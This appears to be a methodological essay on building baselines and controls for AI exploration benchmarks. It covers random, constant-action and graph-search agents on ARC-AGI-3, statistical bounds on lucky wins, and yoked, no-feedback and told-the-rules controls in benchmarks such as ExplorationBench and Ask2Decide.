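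Several groups have since repaired τ-bench. Sierra, the company that maintains it, has revised the airline, retail and telecom tasks, largely with corrections from outside audits. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the 50 airline tasks, leaving out those with faults such as wrong answer keys or answers that break the airline's policy. But correcting the answer key doesn't stop an agent that does nothing from passing the tasks where the right response is to refuse. Scoring for those tasks also has to check that the agent told the customer no.

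In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) do this by having a coding agent write the scoring program for each task. For τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the program receives the conversation and the database before and after each attempt, and the coding agent's instructions require the program to fail any attempt that does nothing. Whatever the repair, rerunning the empty agent on the new version takes a few minutes.

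### Repeating one action

A constant-action agent presses the same key or clicks the same cell until it wins or runs out of actions. Excluding undo, which achieves nothing on its own, an ARC-AGI-3 game has at most five keys and 4,096 cells to click, so there are at most 4,101 such agents. Running them all on a level for 100 actions each takes about 410,000 actions. The ARC Prize Foundation built its game engine to produce at least 1,000 frames per second, so this should take around seven minutes.

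If one of these agents wins, a player can complete the level by pressing one button repeatedly. Reporting only the best of the 4,101 agents would be misleading, though, because a newcomer doesn't know which button to press. If one of five keys wins, an agent that picks a key at random and sticks to it wins 20% of the time. An agent that tries the keys in turn always wins, but the actions it spends on the wrong keys have to count against its budget.

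Constant-action agents reveal some flaws that random play would miss. In *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), AI models took ten psychology experiments through a web browser. In one, the player repeatedly decides whether to keep harvesting a patch or travel to a new one. The original scoring rewarded staying more often and for longer, so an agent that always stayed would have scored very well on three of the measures. The models chose to stay 96% of the time, and the stay rate was their best result in this experiment. But players should leave a patch once it yields less than the average for the environment, so the researchers stopped scoring all three measures.

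### Acting at random

The random agent picks uniformly among the available actions, but this definition leaves open what counts as an action. In a game with clicking, the agent might choose among the 4,096 cells or the handful of coloured shapes on the screen. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) tested both versions on the six games of the 2025 preview, with 4,000 actions per game. On the three public games, the agent choosing among cells completed three levels in total, while the agent choosing among shapes completed five levels of vc33 and two of ft09. Most people would call both agents random, so anyone who reports a random baseline should say what the agent was choosing from.

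A random agent's score provides an estimate of how often luck alone succeeds or, where the score isn't a simple win or loss, how many points luck alone earns. Fernandez and colleagues call this the chance floor. They ran an agent that presses random valid keys on their ten tasks, with ten sessions per task, and scored it with the same code as the models. It averaged 31.3 out of 100. At least 15 of those points came from always reaching the end of the experiment, which none of the four models did. One model, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, averaged 26.4, below the floor, largely because it abandoned many sessions. In the foraging experiment, all four models scored below the floor.

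Fernandez and colleagues also used random play to find bad measures. Half of the total score depends on whether the data show patterns that people reliably produce. An effect in the expected direction earns full marks if it is statistically significant and half marks if it is weaker. After the first set of random runs, they changed four of these measures because random play passed them too easily.

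Three of the four criteria were in Tiny Alchemy, a game about combining elements to discover new ones. The researchers tightened two of them, and a player now has to exceed the best that random play achieves in both the rate of discoveries and the share of combinations that are new. They dropped the third, which gave players credit for preferring elements that lead to many further combinations, because random play happened to pick those elements often. The fourth was in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where any cooperation used to be enough. Now the player has to cooperate in more than half of the rounds that follow cooperation by the opponent.

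The published results suggest that the revision worked. Across 39 patterns, the random agent got full marks in 15 of the 384 cases where a test was possible. That is 3.9%, close to the 5% false-positive rate of each test. The floor for this part of the score is still 0.184 out of 1, and most of it must come from the half marks, because random data shows a weak effect in the right direction about half the time.

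Ten sessions are enough to show that a random agent nearly always passes a measure, but showing that it rarely passes requires more.

### How many failures are enough

Suppose a random agent has an unknown chance p of winning a level in one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it loses all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on p, we find the value at which a complete failure would have only a 5% chance:

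(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After ten failures the exact bound is 26%, slightly below the approximation's 30%. So when the random agent fails a CogArena measure in all ten sessions, its true pass rate could still be one in four. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts without a pass. A single pass raises the bound to 4.7/n, and the same claim then takes about 47,000 attempts.

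These numbers are for one level. If a benchmark has 25 games with six levels each, and someone wants 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1 in 10,000 on all 150 levels, the allowance for error on each level shrinks to 0.05/150. The numerator then becomes ln 3,000, or about 8, so each level needs around 80,000 failed attempts. At 100 actions per attempt and 1,000 actions per second, this takes a little over two hours per level, so there is no good reason to stop at ten or a hundred runs with games this fast.

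The same formula shows how quickly small chances add up. The Foundation calculates that random play wins the first level of ls20 exactly once in 355 attempts. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one win is

1 − (354/355)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 94%,

and it passes 50% at the 246th attempt. Even on a level where random play wins once in 10,000 attempts, an agent that gets 1,000 attempts has a chance of nearly 10%. A win rate without the number of attempts allowed therefore says little about whether luck could explain a result.

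Before release, the Foundation ran random play on each ARC-AGI-3 game in three stages. The first lasted up to 50,000 steps and was meant to confirm that no level could be beaten by accident. The second extended to 1,000,000 steps, and every level after the first had to remain unbeaten. The third, also 1,000,000 steps, covered all levels and was mainly for finding crashes and other faults. Separately, the Foundation's threshold for accepting a level was that random play should win it no more than 1 in 10,000 times.

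However, a single attempt can take many steps. If an attempt lasts 100 steps, a run of 1,000,000 steps contains 10,000 attempts, and if none of them wins, the upper bound on the chance of winning an attempt is 3 in 10,000. Random runs of this length can't support the threshold on their own unless attempts are much shorter. The Foundation's second method, described below, can calculate the chance directly.

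First levels are exempt from the threshold because they serve as tutorials. The first level of ls20 is 28 times easier for random play than the threshold allows. A random run of 50,000 steps, split into attempts of 100 actions, would beat it about three times in four, so in practice the exemption must apply to the first check as well.

Random play is also a weak baseline, which matters more than the exact threshold. Suppose a level has four keys, and a player wins by pressing the right-hand key seven times in a row, but any other key ends the attempt. A random agent wins on average once in 4⁷, or 16,384, attempts, so the level passes the Foundation's test even though a constant-action agent that presses only the right-hand key wins in seven actions.

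### Trying every short sequence

Some levels can be won with a short sequence that uses more than one key. To find it, an agent can try every sequence up to some length, resetting the level after each one. With four keys, there are 16,384 sequences of seven actions, and trying them all takes at most 114,688 actions plus the resets. This also covers all shorter sequences, since each one is the start of a seven-action sequence.

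If the game always responds in the same way to the same actions, a search that tries every sequence of up to seven actions and fails proves that no win that short exists. Random runs cannot prove this, however many there are. But the number of sequences grows quickly, and with 4,096 cells to click, there are already nearly 17 million sequences of two clicks. If the agent clicks only on shapes, and there are 20, it can try all 8,000 sequences of three clicks, but even then it is of little use beyond the early levels. According to the Foundation, people need fewer than five actions for the first level of vc33 and about 50 for the sixth.

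In a repeatable game, any level that someone has won has a winning sequence of actions, so the important measure is how much searching it took to find one. In the example with seven key presses, a limit of 100 actions allows 14 attempts. If only one sequence wins and a blind agent has no reason to try it early, the agent has less than a 0.1% chance of finding it. The useful figures to report are therefore the share of sequences that win and the number of actions the agent used before it found one.

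Atari benchmarks had this problem in the 2010s. The games were deterministic and started the same way each time, so an agent could memorise a long sequence of actions and replay it without looking at the screen. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2018), Machado and colleagues recommended "sticky actions", which give the game a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of taking the new one. This breaks a memorised sequence and forces agents to react to the screen, but they can still do so by memorising a good response to each screen instead of exploring. ARC-AGI-3 has no sticky actions, and the Foundation itself released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human play.

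Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) studied 155 deterministic environments from common benchmarks, including Atari games. They defined an "effective horizon", roughly how many steps an agent must look ahead if it judges each position by playing randomly from there. Learning agents tended to succeed where the action that looked best under random play was also the best action overall, and to fail where it wasn't. A benchmark can therefore be hard for a purely random agent but easy for one that uses random play to choose its actions.

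### Searching a graph of states

Unlike a random or constant-action agent, a search agent remembers which states of the game it has visited. It treats each state as a point and each action as an arrow from one point to another. Two routes that lead to the same state then meet at one point, so the agent doesn't have to search everything beyond it twice.

The Foundation builds such graphs to check its games. Starting from the beginning of a level, its program tries the available actions in each state, records where they lead, and marks the states in which the level is won. It identifies states by the picture together with hidden information that a player can't see. If the graph is complete, it gives the exact chance that random play wins. For a state s with m available actions, that chance is the average over the states s′ to which the actions lead:

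W(s) = (1/m) Σ W(s′),

where W is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Solving these equations for the starting state would give a figure like the 1 in 355 for ls20. The graph of that level has three repeating parts because the player has three lives. If the lives are identical, random play wins on each one about once in 1,064 tries.

Many levels have too many states to map in full, but the Foundation says its program can still bound the chance of a random win. One way is to count every unexplored arrow as a loss for the lower bound and as a win for the upper bound.

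Rudakov and colleagues' agent has to map the game while it plays, using only what is on the screen. It divides each picture into connected patches of one colour and tries to mask out the status bar, because a counter that changes every turn would make every screen look new. It then sorts the patches into five priority groups, based on how clickable their size, shape and colour make them look. In each state, it tries a random untested action from the top group. If none is left, it takes the shortest known route to a state that has one. When no such states remain, it moves on to the next group. It does not try to work out what objects do or what the goal is.

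The researchers added these parts one at a time to a random agent and gave each version 4,000 actions per game. The plain random agent completed nine levels across the six games, including six on the private games. Dividing the screen into patches helped on the click-based games. Preferring untested actions, without using the graph to travel back to them, made results slightly worse on one private game. The complete agent finished 19 levels, ten of them private. The best entry based on a language model, which used GPT-4.1 to write programs that played the games, completed five private levels in its official run of about 4,000 actions per game. Because it ran only once, its one-level deficit against the random agent means little, but its five-level deficit against the complete agent is harder to dismiss. GPT-4.1 is also long out of date.

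With up to eight hours, the graph agent completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels. The table gives the median number of actions it needed for each level over five runs. An asterisk means it completed the level in only some runs, and a dash means it completed the level in none or the game has no such level.

| Game | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ft09 | 125 | 177 | 20,000 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
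| ls20 | 124 | 3,200 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| vc33 | 9 | 7 | 36 | 321 | 287 | 69,000* | 4,700* | 917* | – |
| sp80 | 227 | 36,000 | 39,000* | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| lp85 | 143 | 2,900 | 17,000 | 1,600 | 4,600* | 13,000* | 335* | 9,900* | – |
| as66 | 39 | 44 | 123 | 99 | 2,200 | 1,300 | 363 | 1,300 | 3,400 |

The search took a median of 100 actions or fewer on only six of the 52 levels, all in vc33 and as66. On these six, a system could win without working out any of the rules, about as fast as many people do. On most of the others, the search succeeded only because it was allowed thousands of actions, and a tight limit would have stopped it.

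Search did well in the preview contest generally. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) lists the entries by method, and the four that completed the most levels, with 18, 13, 12 and 11, all carry the label "smart random". The graph agent of Rudakov and colleagues came third. No entry that used a language model completed more than five. (The order by score is different, because the score also depends on the number of actions.)

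The winner, StochasticGoose, began vc33 with nearly 350 clicks that did nothing, then learned which parts of the screen responded to clicks and concentrated on those. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, discarded actions that led in circles or changed nothing. Each time it made progress, it trained a small neural network to estimate which moves had led there. Both agents learned something, so they were not quite random, but they mostly learned where to click and which moves led to progress, which is far less than understanding a game's rules.

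ARC Prize concluded that players could brute-force some of the preview games without reasoning, and promised to make future games more resistant. The random agent's results support this conclusion. With 4,000 actions per game, it completed six levels across three private games, so at least three of those levels came after a game's first level. The Foundation later required that no level after the first be solvable in 1,000,000 random steps, and under that rule it would presumably have sent those games back to their developers. The preview is therefore poor evidence about the games released in 2026, though it shows why they needed the extra checks.

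If a graph search maps every reachable state and finds no win, either the level is broken or the search has treated two different states as one because they look alike. More often, a graph search fails because it runs out of time, which shows only that the level has more states than the search could cover. Rudakov and colleagues' method also assumes that the screen shows everything relevant and that actions have predictable results. The last level of ls20 shows the player only part of the map, so even a much faster version of the method might fail there.

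### Budgets, resets and seeds

A simple agent should get the same number of actions as the systems it is compared with. The official limit is five times the human baseline. If the sixth level of vc33 still takes people about 50 actions, a model gets about 250, so the 69,000-action win in the table is not evidence that a model could win by search on the leaderboard. On the first level, which takes people at most four actions, the limit would be no more than 20. The graph agent took a median of nine actions there, but its slowest run took 24. Plotting levels completed against actions taken, as Rudakov and colleagues do, lets readers apply any limit they choose.

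Budgets can also differ by accident. In Tiny Alchemy, the models could try up to 200 combinations, while the random agent made only 80. Fernandez and colleagues point out that the random agent's result is therefore a reference at a smaller budget, not a matched comparison.

Resets also need a rule. An agent that can restart a level without penalty can try thousands of short sequences, whereas one whose actions are counted across all its attempts can't. Resets are easy to get wrong in code, too. In the official contest run, Rudakov and colleagues' agent didn't mark an action as tested if it caused a reset, so it could keep repeating that action and resetting the game. It completed 12 private levels, compared with a median of 16 after the researchers fixed the fault. Researchers should check that a simple agent can win a level known to be easy before they draw conclusions from its failure.

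Random and search agents need to be run with many seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices). On the second level of lp85, the graph agent took between 1,100 and 32,000 actions over five runs, so the level's measured difficulty could have varied about 30-fold depending on which single run was used. A constant-action agent in a deterministic game needs only one run. Running it 30,000 times would give the same result each time, so the 3/n rule doesn't apply to those repeats.

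Testers also need to report results separately for each level. An average over a game can hide one level that random play wins half the time among several that it never wins. Levels come in order, so an agent that gets stuck on one never attempts the next. The table has dashes for ft09 from the fourth level on, but the search got stuck on the fourth and never attempted the later ones. To find out whether search can solve a later level, a tester has to start the agent on that level.

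For each level, the most informative figure is the highest success rate that any simple agent reached within the budget, provided the tester chose the agents beforehand. If a graph search wins a level 30% of the time within that budget, a win there is weak evidence of exploration, even if random agents win it only once in 10,000 attempts.

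## Running controls that remove feedback or choice

A random agent differs from a strong AI system in nearly every way. It has no background knowledge, such as that keys open doors, and it doesn't plan or explore. Any of these differences could explain why a system wins levels that random play almost never wins. To find out how much exploration contributes, a tester has to keep the system's knowledge and planning ability the same and change only one thing that exploration depends on.

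### Blindfolded agents

AI researchers have long done something similar with partial-input baselines, which are models given only part of the information a task is supposed to require. In embodied question answering, an agent starts somewhere in a simulated house with a question such as "What color is the car?" It should walk to the car, look at it and answer. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues, 2018) tested programs that read the question but never see the house. One of them gives the most common answer to that question in the training data, and it was right 48.45% of the time. The best published system that walked through the house beat that score only when it started close to the object. It scored 53.58% from ten steps away and 44.32% from fifty.

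The shortcut worked because all but 6 of the 933 test questions were also in the training data, and some answers were much more common than others. A cruder baseline that always gave the most common answer in the whole dataset would not have revealed this shortcut. It scored only 17.15%, and every walking system looks competent by comparison.

A successful baseline of this kind shows that a shortcut exists, but not that other models use it (*Auditing Failure Attribution*, 2026). The walking systems can't have relied on the shortcut alone, since their scores depended on where they started. *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (Wu, Jiang and Yang, 2019) adds that the blindfolded agent navigates no better than chance, and suggests scoring how close an agent gets to the object as well as its answer.

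In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) argue that random and majority-answer baselines are not enough and that researchers should also test the full model with one input removed. They retrained the model with either the pictures or the words replaced by zeros, which kept its architecture and size the same. On an updated version of the house questions, the full model scored 64.0%, the model given only the question 48.8%, and the majority answer 19.8%. About two thirds of the full model's lead over the majority answer therefore didn't depend on the pictures.

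Better design can remove such a shortcut. In another dataset that Thomason and colleagues tested, the designers placed the objects at random to make the answers harder to guess. The full model scored 88.3% in unfamiliar rooms, while the models with one input missing scored 41.7% and 43.5%, at or near the 41.7% baseline.

They also found that the result of such a comparison can depend on how the models are trained. In a task about following written directions through scans of real homes, the model without vision reached its destination in unfamiliar homes more often than the full model, 22.1% of the time against 19.6%. With a different training method on the same task, the full model was ahead, 21.8% to 13.9%. A task can therefore appear not to require vision when the full model is just using vision poorly.

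### Four controls

A game without instructions allows more controls than a camera does. The no-feedback control gives the system the usual number of turns but no results from the environment. The fixed-probe control gives it the results of a probe sequence that is the same for every system. The replay control gives it the probes and results from one of its own earlier runs, without letting it choose the probes. The told-the-rules control gives it the hidden rules, so it has nothing left to discover.

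Each control bears on one of the three conditions a task has to meet before it requires exploration.

| Control | Condition it tests | What supports the condition |
|---|---|---|
| No-feedback | later observations matter | the system does worse than in its normal runs |
| Told-the-rules | uncertainty about the rules matters | the system does better than without feedback |
| Fixed-probe | the choice of probes matters | the system does worse than with its own probes |
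| Replay | choosing matters even when the evidence is the same | the system does worse than in its normal runs |

The difference between the told-the-rules control and the no-feedback control measures how much there was to gain from knowing the rules. Comparing the told-the-rules control with the system's normal runs instead shows how much the system loses by failing to discover them. That loss may be zero even on a task that is all about discovery, because a perfect explorer finds out all the rules anyway and may not score higher when told them.

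Scores on the fixed-probe control depend heavily on which probes the tester chooses. On the eight-button machine with four actions, a system that receives the results of the three scans that always identify the winner does as well as one that chooses its own scans. If the tester scans button 1 three times instead, the system wins only a quarter of the time. A low score on this control therefore shows that some probes are much worse than others, but not that a system has to choose its own.

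### Two worlds with false manuals

*ExplorationBench* ran all four controls on ten AI systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its two worlds with partly false manuals are AlienCode, the programming language that turns 100 into 127, and AlienLogic, a system of formal proof.

AlienCode has 31 rules to discover. The 127 is the bitwise exclusive or of 100 and 27, which has a 1 wherever their binary digits differ. Inside a function, the interpreter uses 53 instead of 27. The PLUCK operator, which takes one item out of a list, counts positions from one, although the manual says zero. Some rules are red herrings that work as expected. AlienLogic has 24 altered rules of inference. One lets a proof cite each premise only once, which makes some ordinary theorems unprovable. A system gets credit for those theorems only if it declines to prove them.

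A system starts with the manual and a few worked examples, ten in AlienCode and eight in AlienLogic. In each of four rounds, it can try up to 12 programs or proofs. After every round, it answers the 70 unseen tasks three times in copies of the conversation, which the researchers then discard so the system can't learn from the test. An interpreter or a proof checker marks the answers. Every system made three full runs in each world but, with one exception, only one run under each control.

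The main score is the best of the three runs. The table gives the median over the ten systems, or the range where no median is available.

| Condition | AlienCode | AlienLogic |
|---|---|---|
| Before exploring | at most 15.7% | 33.8–51.9% |
| No feedback | 0.5–11.0% | within about 14 points of answering at once |
| Fixed probes | median 5.7% | 22.1 points below replay (median) |
| Replay of the best run's probes | median 41.2% | level with the best run |
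| Own probes, best of three runs | median 67.4%, top 89.0% | median 75.7%, top 81.0% |
| Told the rules at the start | median 53.1% | median 98.1% |

Feedback clearly helps in AlienCode. No system scored above 11.0% without it, while nine of the ten averaged between 24.8% and 79.5% over their three normal runs. The exception, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaged 7.3% and may have learned almost nothing useful.

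Extra turns without feedback can make a system perform worse, though. After the worked examples, Kimi K3 correctly stated 16 of AlienCode's rules. It then spent four rounds thinking without any results, grew increasingly doubtful about what the examples had shown, and ended with one correct rule. Its accuracy fell from 1.4% to 0.5%. When a control lowers a system's score like this, comparing against it overstates the value of feedback. Accuracy in AlienCode was too low to fall far, but in AlienLogic the extra turns lowered three systems' scores, one of them by 14.3 points. A tester can guard against this by also having the system answer straight away and using the higher of the two scores as the baseline.

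### Does choosing the probes help?

The researchers conclude that exploration "works best when the system designs its own experiments". In AlienCode, nine of the ten systems scored higher with their own probes than under replay, by a median of 17.4 points. The world always responds the same way to a given probe, so the replayed probes gave the same results. If the comparison is fair, the difference must come from choosing the probes.

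The comparison isn't quite fair because it sets the best of three runs against a single replay. AlienCode scores vary widely between runs of the same system. For example, Kimi K3 ended one run at 5.7% and another at 79.0%. For the median system, picking the best of three runs adds 15.4 points over the three-run average, which is nearly all of the 17.4-point difference.

If we use each system's average over three runs instead of its best, most of the advantage disappears. The median of these averages is 43.0%, compared with 41.2% under replay. The result for nine systems out of ten is also weaker evidence than it seems. If choosing made no difference, a replay would be like a fourth ordinary run, and the best of the first three would still beat it three times out of four. There would then be a 24% chance of nine or more wins among ten systems.

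Hy4 preview is the only system whose probes the researchers replayed more than once. The three replays ended at 47.1%, 10.0% and 46.7%, an average of 34.6%, while its own runs averaged 30.2%. The system saw the same results from the same programs in each replay, so the differences between the scores also show how much depends on how a system uses its evidence.

Using averages introduces a bias in the other direction, because the researchers replayed the probes from each system's best run, which were probably better than its usual ones. A replay that only matches the system's average may therefore hide a real benefit of choosing. A cleaner test would replay all three runs of every system and compare the average of the replays with the average of the originals. That takes 30 replays per world, and repeating each one several times would be better, given how much Hy4 preview's results varied.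 Until someone runs that test, the results in AlienCode are compatible with either a useful benefit from choosing or none.

In AlienLogic, the published comparison already shows no benefit from letting the system choose its own probes, with a median difference of 0.2 points between the best run and the replay. The same selection effect is present but smaller, at about 6 points for the median system. So a single replay of the best run's probes scored somewhat higher than an average run in which the system chose for itself. Good evidence seems to improve AlienLogic scores more than the freedom to collect it does.

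The difference between replayed and fixed probes is better supported. It is 41.2% against 5.7% in AlienCode and a median of 22.1 points in AlienLogic, with one run per system in both conditions (apart from the extra replays of Hy4 preview). The replayed probes had the advantage of coming from a successful run, but this fits the purpose of the comparison, which is to show that some probes teach a system far more than others. The amount of probing can't explain the difference, because the number of fixed probes was based on Grok 4.6's best run.

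However, the fixed sequence was weak, because a program drew it from a pool of grammatically valid templates without regard to what the probes might reveal. By contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a probe in its first round that used PLUCK and a related operator on one list. The output exposed the two position rules that 51 of the 70 tasks depend on, and the system's accuracy rose from 11.0% to 81.9% in that round. A fixed sequence that included this probe might have helped every system. The results show that the choice of probes matters in both worlds, but they don't settle whether each system has to choose its own probes in response to what it has just seen.

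### What psychologists know about replay

Psychologists call this design a yoked control because it ties one learner to another's choices. They use it to separate selecting evidence from receiving it. Markant and Gureckis (2014) describe this distinction as still poorly understood in *Is it better to select or to receive?*

A known weakness of yoking is that a learner who watches someone test an idea the learner never had may be confused, or may waste effort wondering what the other person was thinking. In *Do it yourself*, Brod, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this mismatch. They taught 95 children aged five to seven what determines how much water an object displaces. Some children predicted each comparison's outcome before seeing it. The others watched the predictions of a fictitious child, which a statistical model generated from starting beliefs like their own. Neither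 group chose the comparisons, so both saw the same kind of evidence. The children who made their own predictions averaged 91% on the final test, compared with 81% for the others, and 75% compared with 67% on questions that applied the idea to new situations. These effects were modest and significant in one-tailed tests, but the two groups' improvement from the first test to the last did not differ significantly.

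Choice does not always improve learning. *No Evidence for Curiosity‐Driven Information Selection Advantage in Infants’ Novel Word Learning* compared infants who chose which objects to hear named with infants who heard the names of objects chosen by another child or at random. All three groups learned the words about equally well.

Even an AI system's own earlier probes can stop fitting its ideas after a few steps of a replay. Hy4 preview's three replays ended so differently that it must have formed different ideas along the way, after which some of the probes would have tested ideas it didn't hold. A lower score under replay could then come from confusion. One way to check would be to ask the system, before each replayed probe, what it would have tried next. If its answers rarely match the probe it gets, the replay removes more than the choice of probes.

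### Telling the system the rules

In AlienLogic, systems that get the rules at the start solve 96 to 100% of the tasks, while no system scored above 81.0% when it had to discover the rules by exploring. Applying the rules is evidently easy for these systems, so nearly all their failures come from not discovering them.

In AlienCode, by contrast, even systems that know all the rules from the start solve only 28.6% to 85.2% of the tasks. For seven of the ten systems, the best exploration run beat the system's score when given the rules, and for five of them the three-run average did too. The researchers attribute this to practice, since exploring means writing dozens of programs in the new language. When they supplied the rules after a system had explored, it did better than with the rules alone in 26 of 30 cases, by a median of 14.5 points. A system's score with the rules alone is therefore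 not a ceiling on what it could achieve, and supplying some practice as well would give something closer to one.

The same control can show when a low score has little to do with exploration. *Witness* (Ning, Liu et al., 2026) uses the ARC-AGI-3 software to present puzzles in which the player draws a path across a grid under hidden rules. Scores use ARC-AGI-3's measure of action efficiency and cover the first five levels of each game. Telling Claude Opus 5 the rules raised its score from 59.9 to 97.8, so finding the rules was its main difficulty. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, improved only from 8.0 to 10.1. Its low score is not evidence that it explores badly, because it could have found every rule and still scored about 10.

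Giving the system the rules also makes the prompt longer and draws attention to particular parts of the game. A tester can check whether these changes affect the score by instead giving the system a text of similar length and style that leaves out the rules.

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses a milder version, which gives the system extra evidence but not the rules themselves. The system makes a series of decisions under a hidden rule that changes partway through without warning, and it can test invented cases at any time. Normally the software deletes completed decisions from the record, so the system has to rely mainly on its own tests. Keeping those decisions in the record raised accuracy by an average of 9.4 points, on a scale where random choices score 0 and the best choices score 100. That suggests the models are better at using evidence than at getting it. But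 one model, Qwen3.8-27B, did worse with the extra evidence and also cut back most on its own testing. Giving a system evidence can change how it explores, so this control can alter more than the evidence available.

### Do the two worlds measure the same ability?

The rank correlation between AlienCode and AlienLogic is 0.35, which is weak evidence that both measure exploration. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, ties for third in AlienCode but comes last in AlienLogic.

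This figure also uses each system's best of three runs. Ranking the systems by their average scores instead gives a correlation of 0.73. The choice between best and average scores matters just as much for discriminant evidence. Exploration scores in AlienCode should correlate more strongly with exploration scores in AlienLogic than with scores on AlienCode's told-the-rules control, which measures how well a system follows known rules.

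| Rank correlation of AlienCode exploration with | Best of three runs | Average of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| AlienLogic exploration | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| AlienCode, told the rules | about 0.75 | 0.49 |

AlienCode looks like a test of whether a system can program in a strange language when systems are compared by their best runs, and more like a test of exploration when they are compared by their averages. The averages are the better guide, because the best of three very uneven runs depends a lot on luck. But with only ten systems, the 95% interval is about −0.4 to 0.8 for a correlation of 0.35 and about 0.2 to 0.9 for a correlation of 0.73.

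Even a reliable 0.73 could come from general ability or from the format, since both worlds use the same protocol and the same kind of false manual.

### How a control can mislead

Some controls make it impossible for the agent to succeed at any task. Suppose a harness lets an agent act only after it has written down a tested hypothesis, and the tester then removes its ability to test anything. The agent never acts and scores zero. This result shows only that an agent can't win without acting, even though it makes exploration seem to account for the agent's entire score. Something similar happened in the 2026 paper on winning all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, where a no-exploration agent refused to act.

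Ning and colleagues' harness avoids this by playing a random action whenever the model doesn't supply one. A more general precaution is to give the restricted agent the rules. If it still scores zero on an easy level, the restriction itself is stopping it from playing.

Even when a control fails for a genuine reason, its failure doesn't prove that the benchmark measures what it claims to. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows this with the SNLI dataset. Each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the task is to decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Feng and colleagues hid a code word in each sentence. For example, A and B together meant "implies", while A and F meant "contradicts". Because the answer depends on both code words, a model that sees only one sentence can't use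 them to do better than chance, but a model that sees both can get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

The real dataset has shortcuts of this kind too. A model that saw only the hypothesis got 70.1% of the answers right. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, which means the model solved 15% of the items that had seemed to require the whole premise. In one item, the added noun "camera" helped the model work out that "The young boy is crying" contradicted a premise it hadn't otherwise seen, apparently because children in front of cameras are usually smiling.

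A game can have the same flaw. For example, a level might show a bar that grows whenever the player gets closer to winning. A system without feedback can't see the bar and loses, but one with feedback can win by repeating whatever makes the bar grow, without learning what any object does. The no-feedback control shows that observations matter, but not that the system used them to learn the rules.

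Filtering out every task that a weak baseline can solve has a related problem. Feng and colleagues describe SWAG, a dataset whose builders chose the incorrect answer options to fool a set of simple models. A stronger model that saw the full question then solved the dataset easily. The ARC Prize Foundation's filter against random play has the same limit.

### Facts that only sound useful

Another option is to build the control into the task. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning problems such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The AI system gets an incomplete set of records. An operator, played by a person or another model, knows several more facts about the day but answers only questions about a specific object, not general ones such as whether there are any other constraints.

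For each hidden fact, an optimisation program computes what it costs not to know it. It looks for the safest plan, meaning the one whose worse case is least bad:

cost of not knowing = minimum over plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true).

The loss is 0 for the best possible plan and 1 for a plan that can't be carried out. A question isn't worth asking if the same plan is best whatever the answer, because skipping the question adds no loss.

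In one problem, vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00, although the records list 11:40. A system that knows only the records loses 0.353 by missing this. Vehicle 2 also has a new deadline, 10:40, but the best plan is the same with or without it. Tang and colleagues call the second fact a twin of the first. It has the same form and sounds just as important, but learning it only reduces the system's uncertainty about the day and doesn't improve the plan. A system that asks about everything will learn both kinds of fact at about the same rate, while one that works out what its plan depends on should learn more of the useful ones.

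The four models that Tang and colleagues tested showed only a slight preference for useful facts over their twins. Before submitting a first plan, GPT-6.1 Sol learned 52% of the useful facts and 41% of the twins, Gemini 3.8 Flash learned 39% and 32%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash learned 43% and 38%. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions. On 17 larger problems the preference disappeared, even though GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions on each.

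Ask2Decide also has a told-the-rules control that gives models all the hidden facts at the start. With those facts, their average loss on the first plan was between 0.03 and 0.26, compared with 0.60 to 0.98 when they had to ask. For every model, missing facts added more to the loss than planning mistakes did.

Game designers could copy the idea of twins by putting two unfamiliar objects that look equally important in a level. Only one would affect how to win, and the objects' roles would be swapped at random between versions. At first, the player can't know which object to test. But once it has some evidence about the goal, a good explorer should use its remaining probes on the object that matters.

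Tang and colleagues judge how well a model asks questions by its first plan alone, because the operator's reaction to a bad plan reveals information. GLM-5.3 Flash asked fewer than one question per problem, yet its loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after the operator rejected its plans and it revised them. The other three models started with losses between 0.60 and 0.82 and finished between 0.42 and 0.45. A benchmark that scored only the final plan would have rated these three almost equally good.

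## Checking what the scoring rule rewards

A benchmark that recorded only wins would give the same credit to an agent that worked out a game's rules in ten actions and one that tried everything for ten thousand. The ARC Prize Foundation counts actions on ARC-AGI-3 to separate the two. An agent that understands a game can head for the goal, while one that tries options blindly uses an action on every wrong one. Time, data and risk are resources too, but the Foundation made what it calls an "opinionated decision" to use actions as a proxy for all of them. Fewer actions usually mean fewer chances to lose a life, and actions can be counted for both people and machines.

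Whether understanding saves enough actions to show up in the score depends on the formula and on the game.

### From actions to a score

The Foundation calls its metric Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. The calculation starts with a single level. Let h be the number of actions in the human baseline and a the number the agent took. A level the agent doesn't finish scores zero, and one it finishes scores

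min(1.15, (h/a)²).

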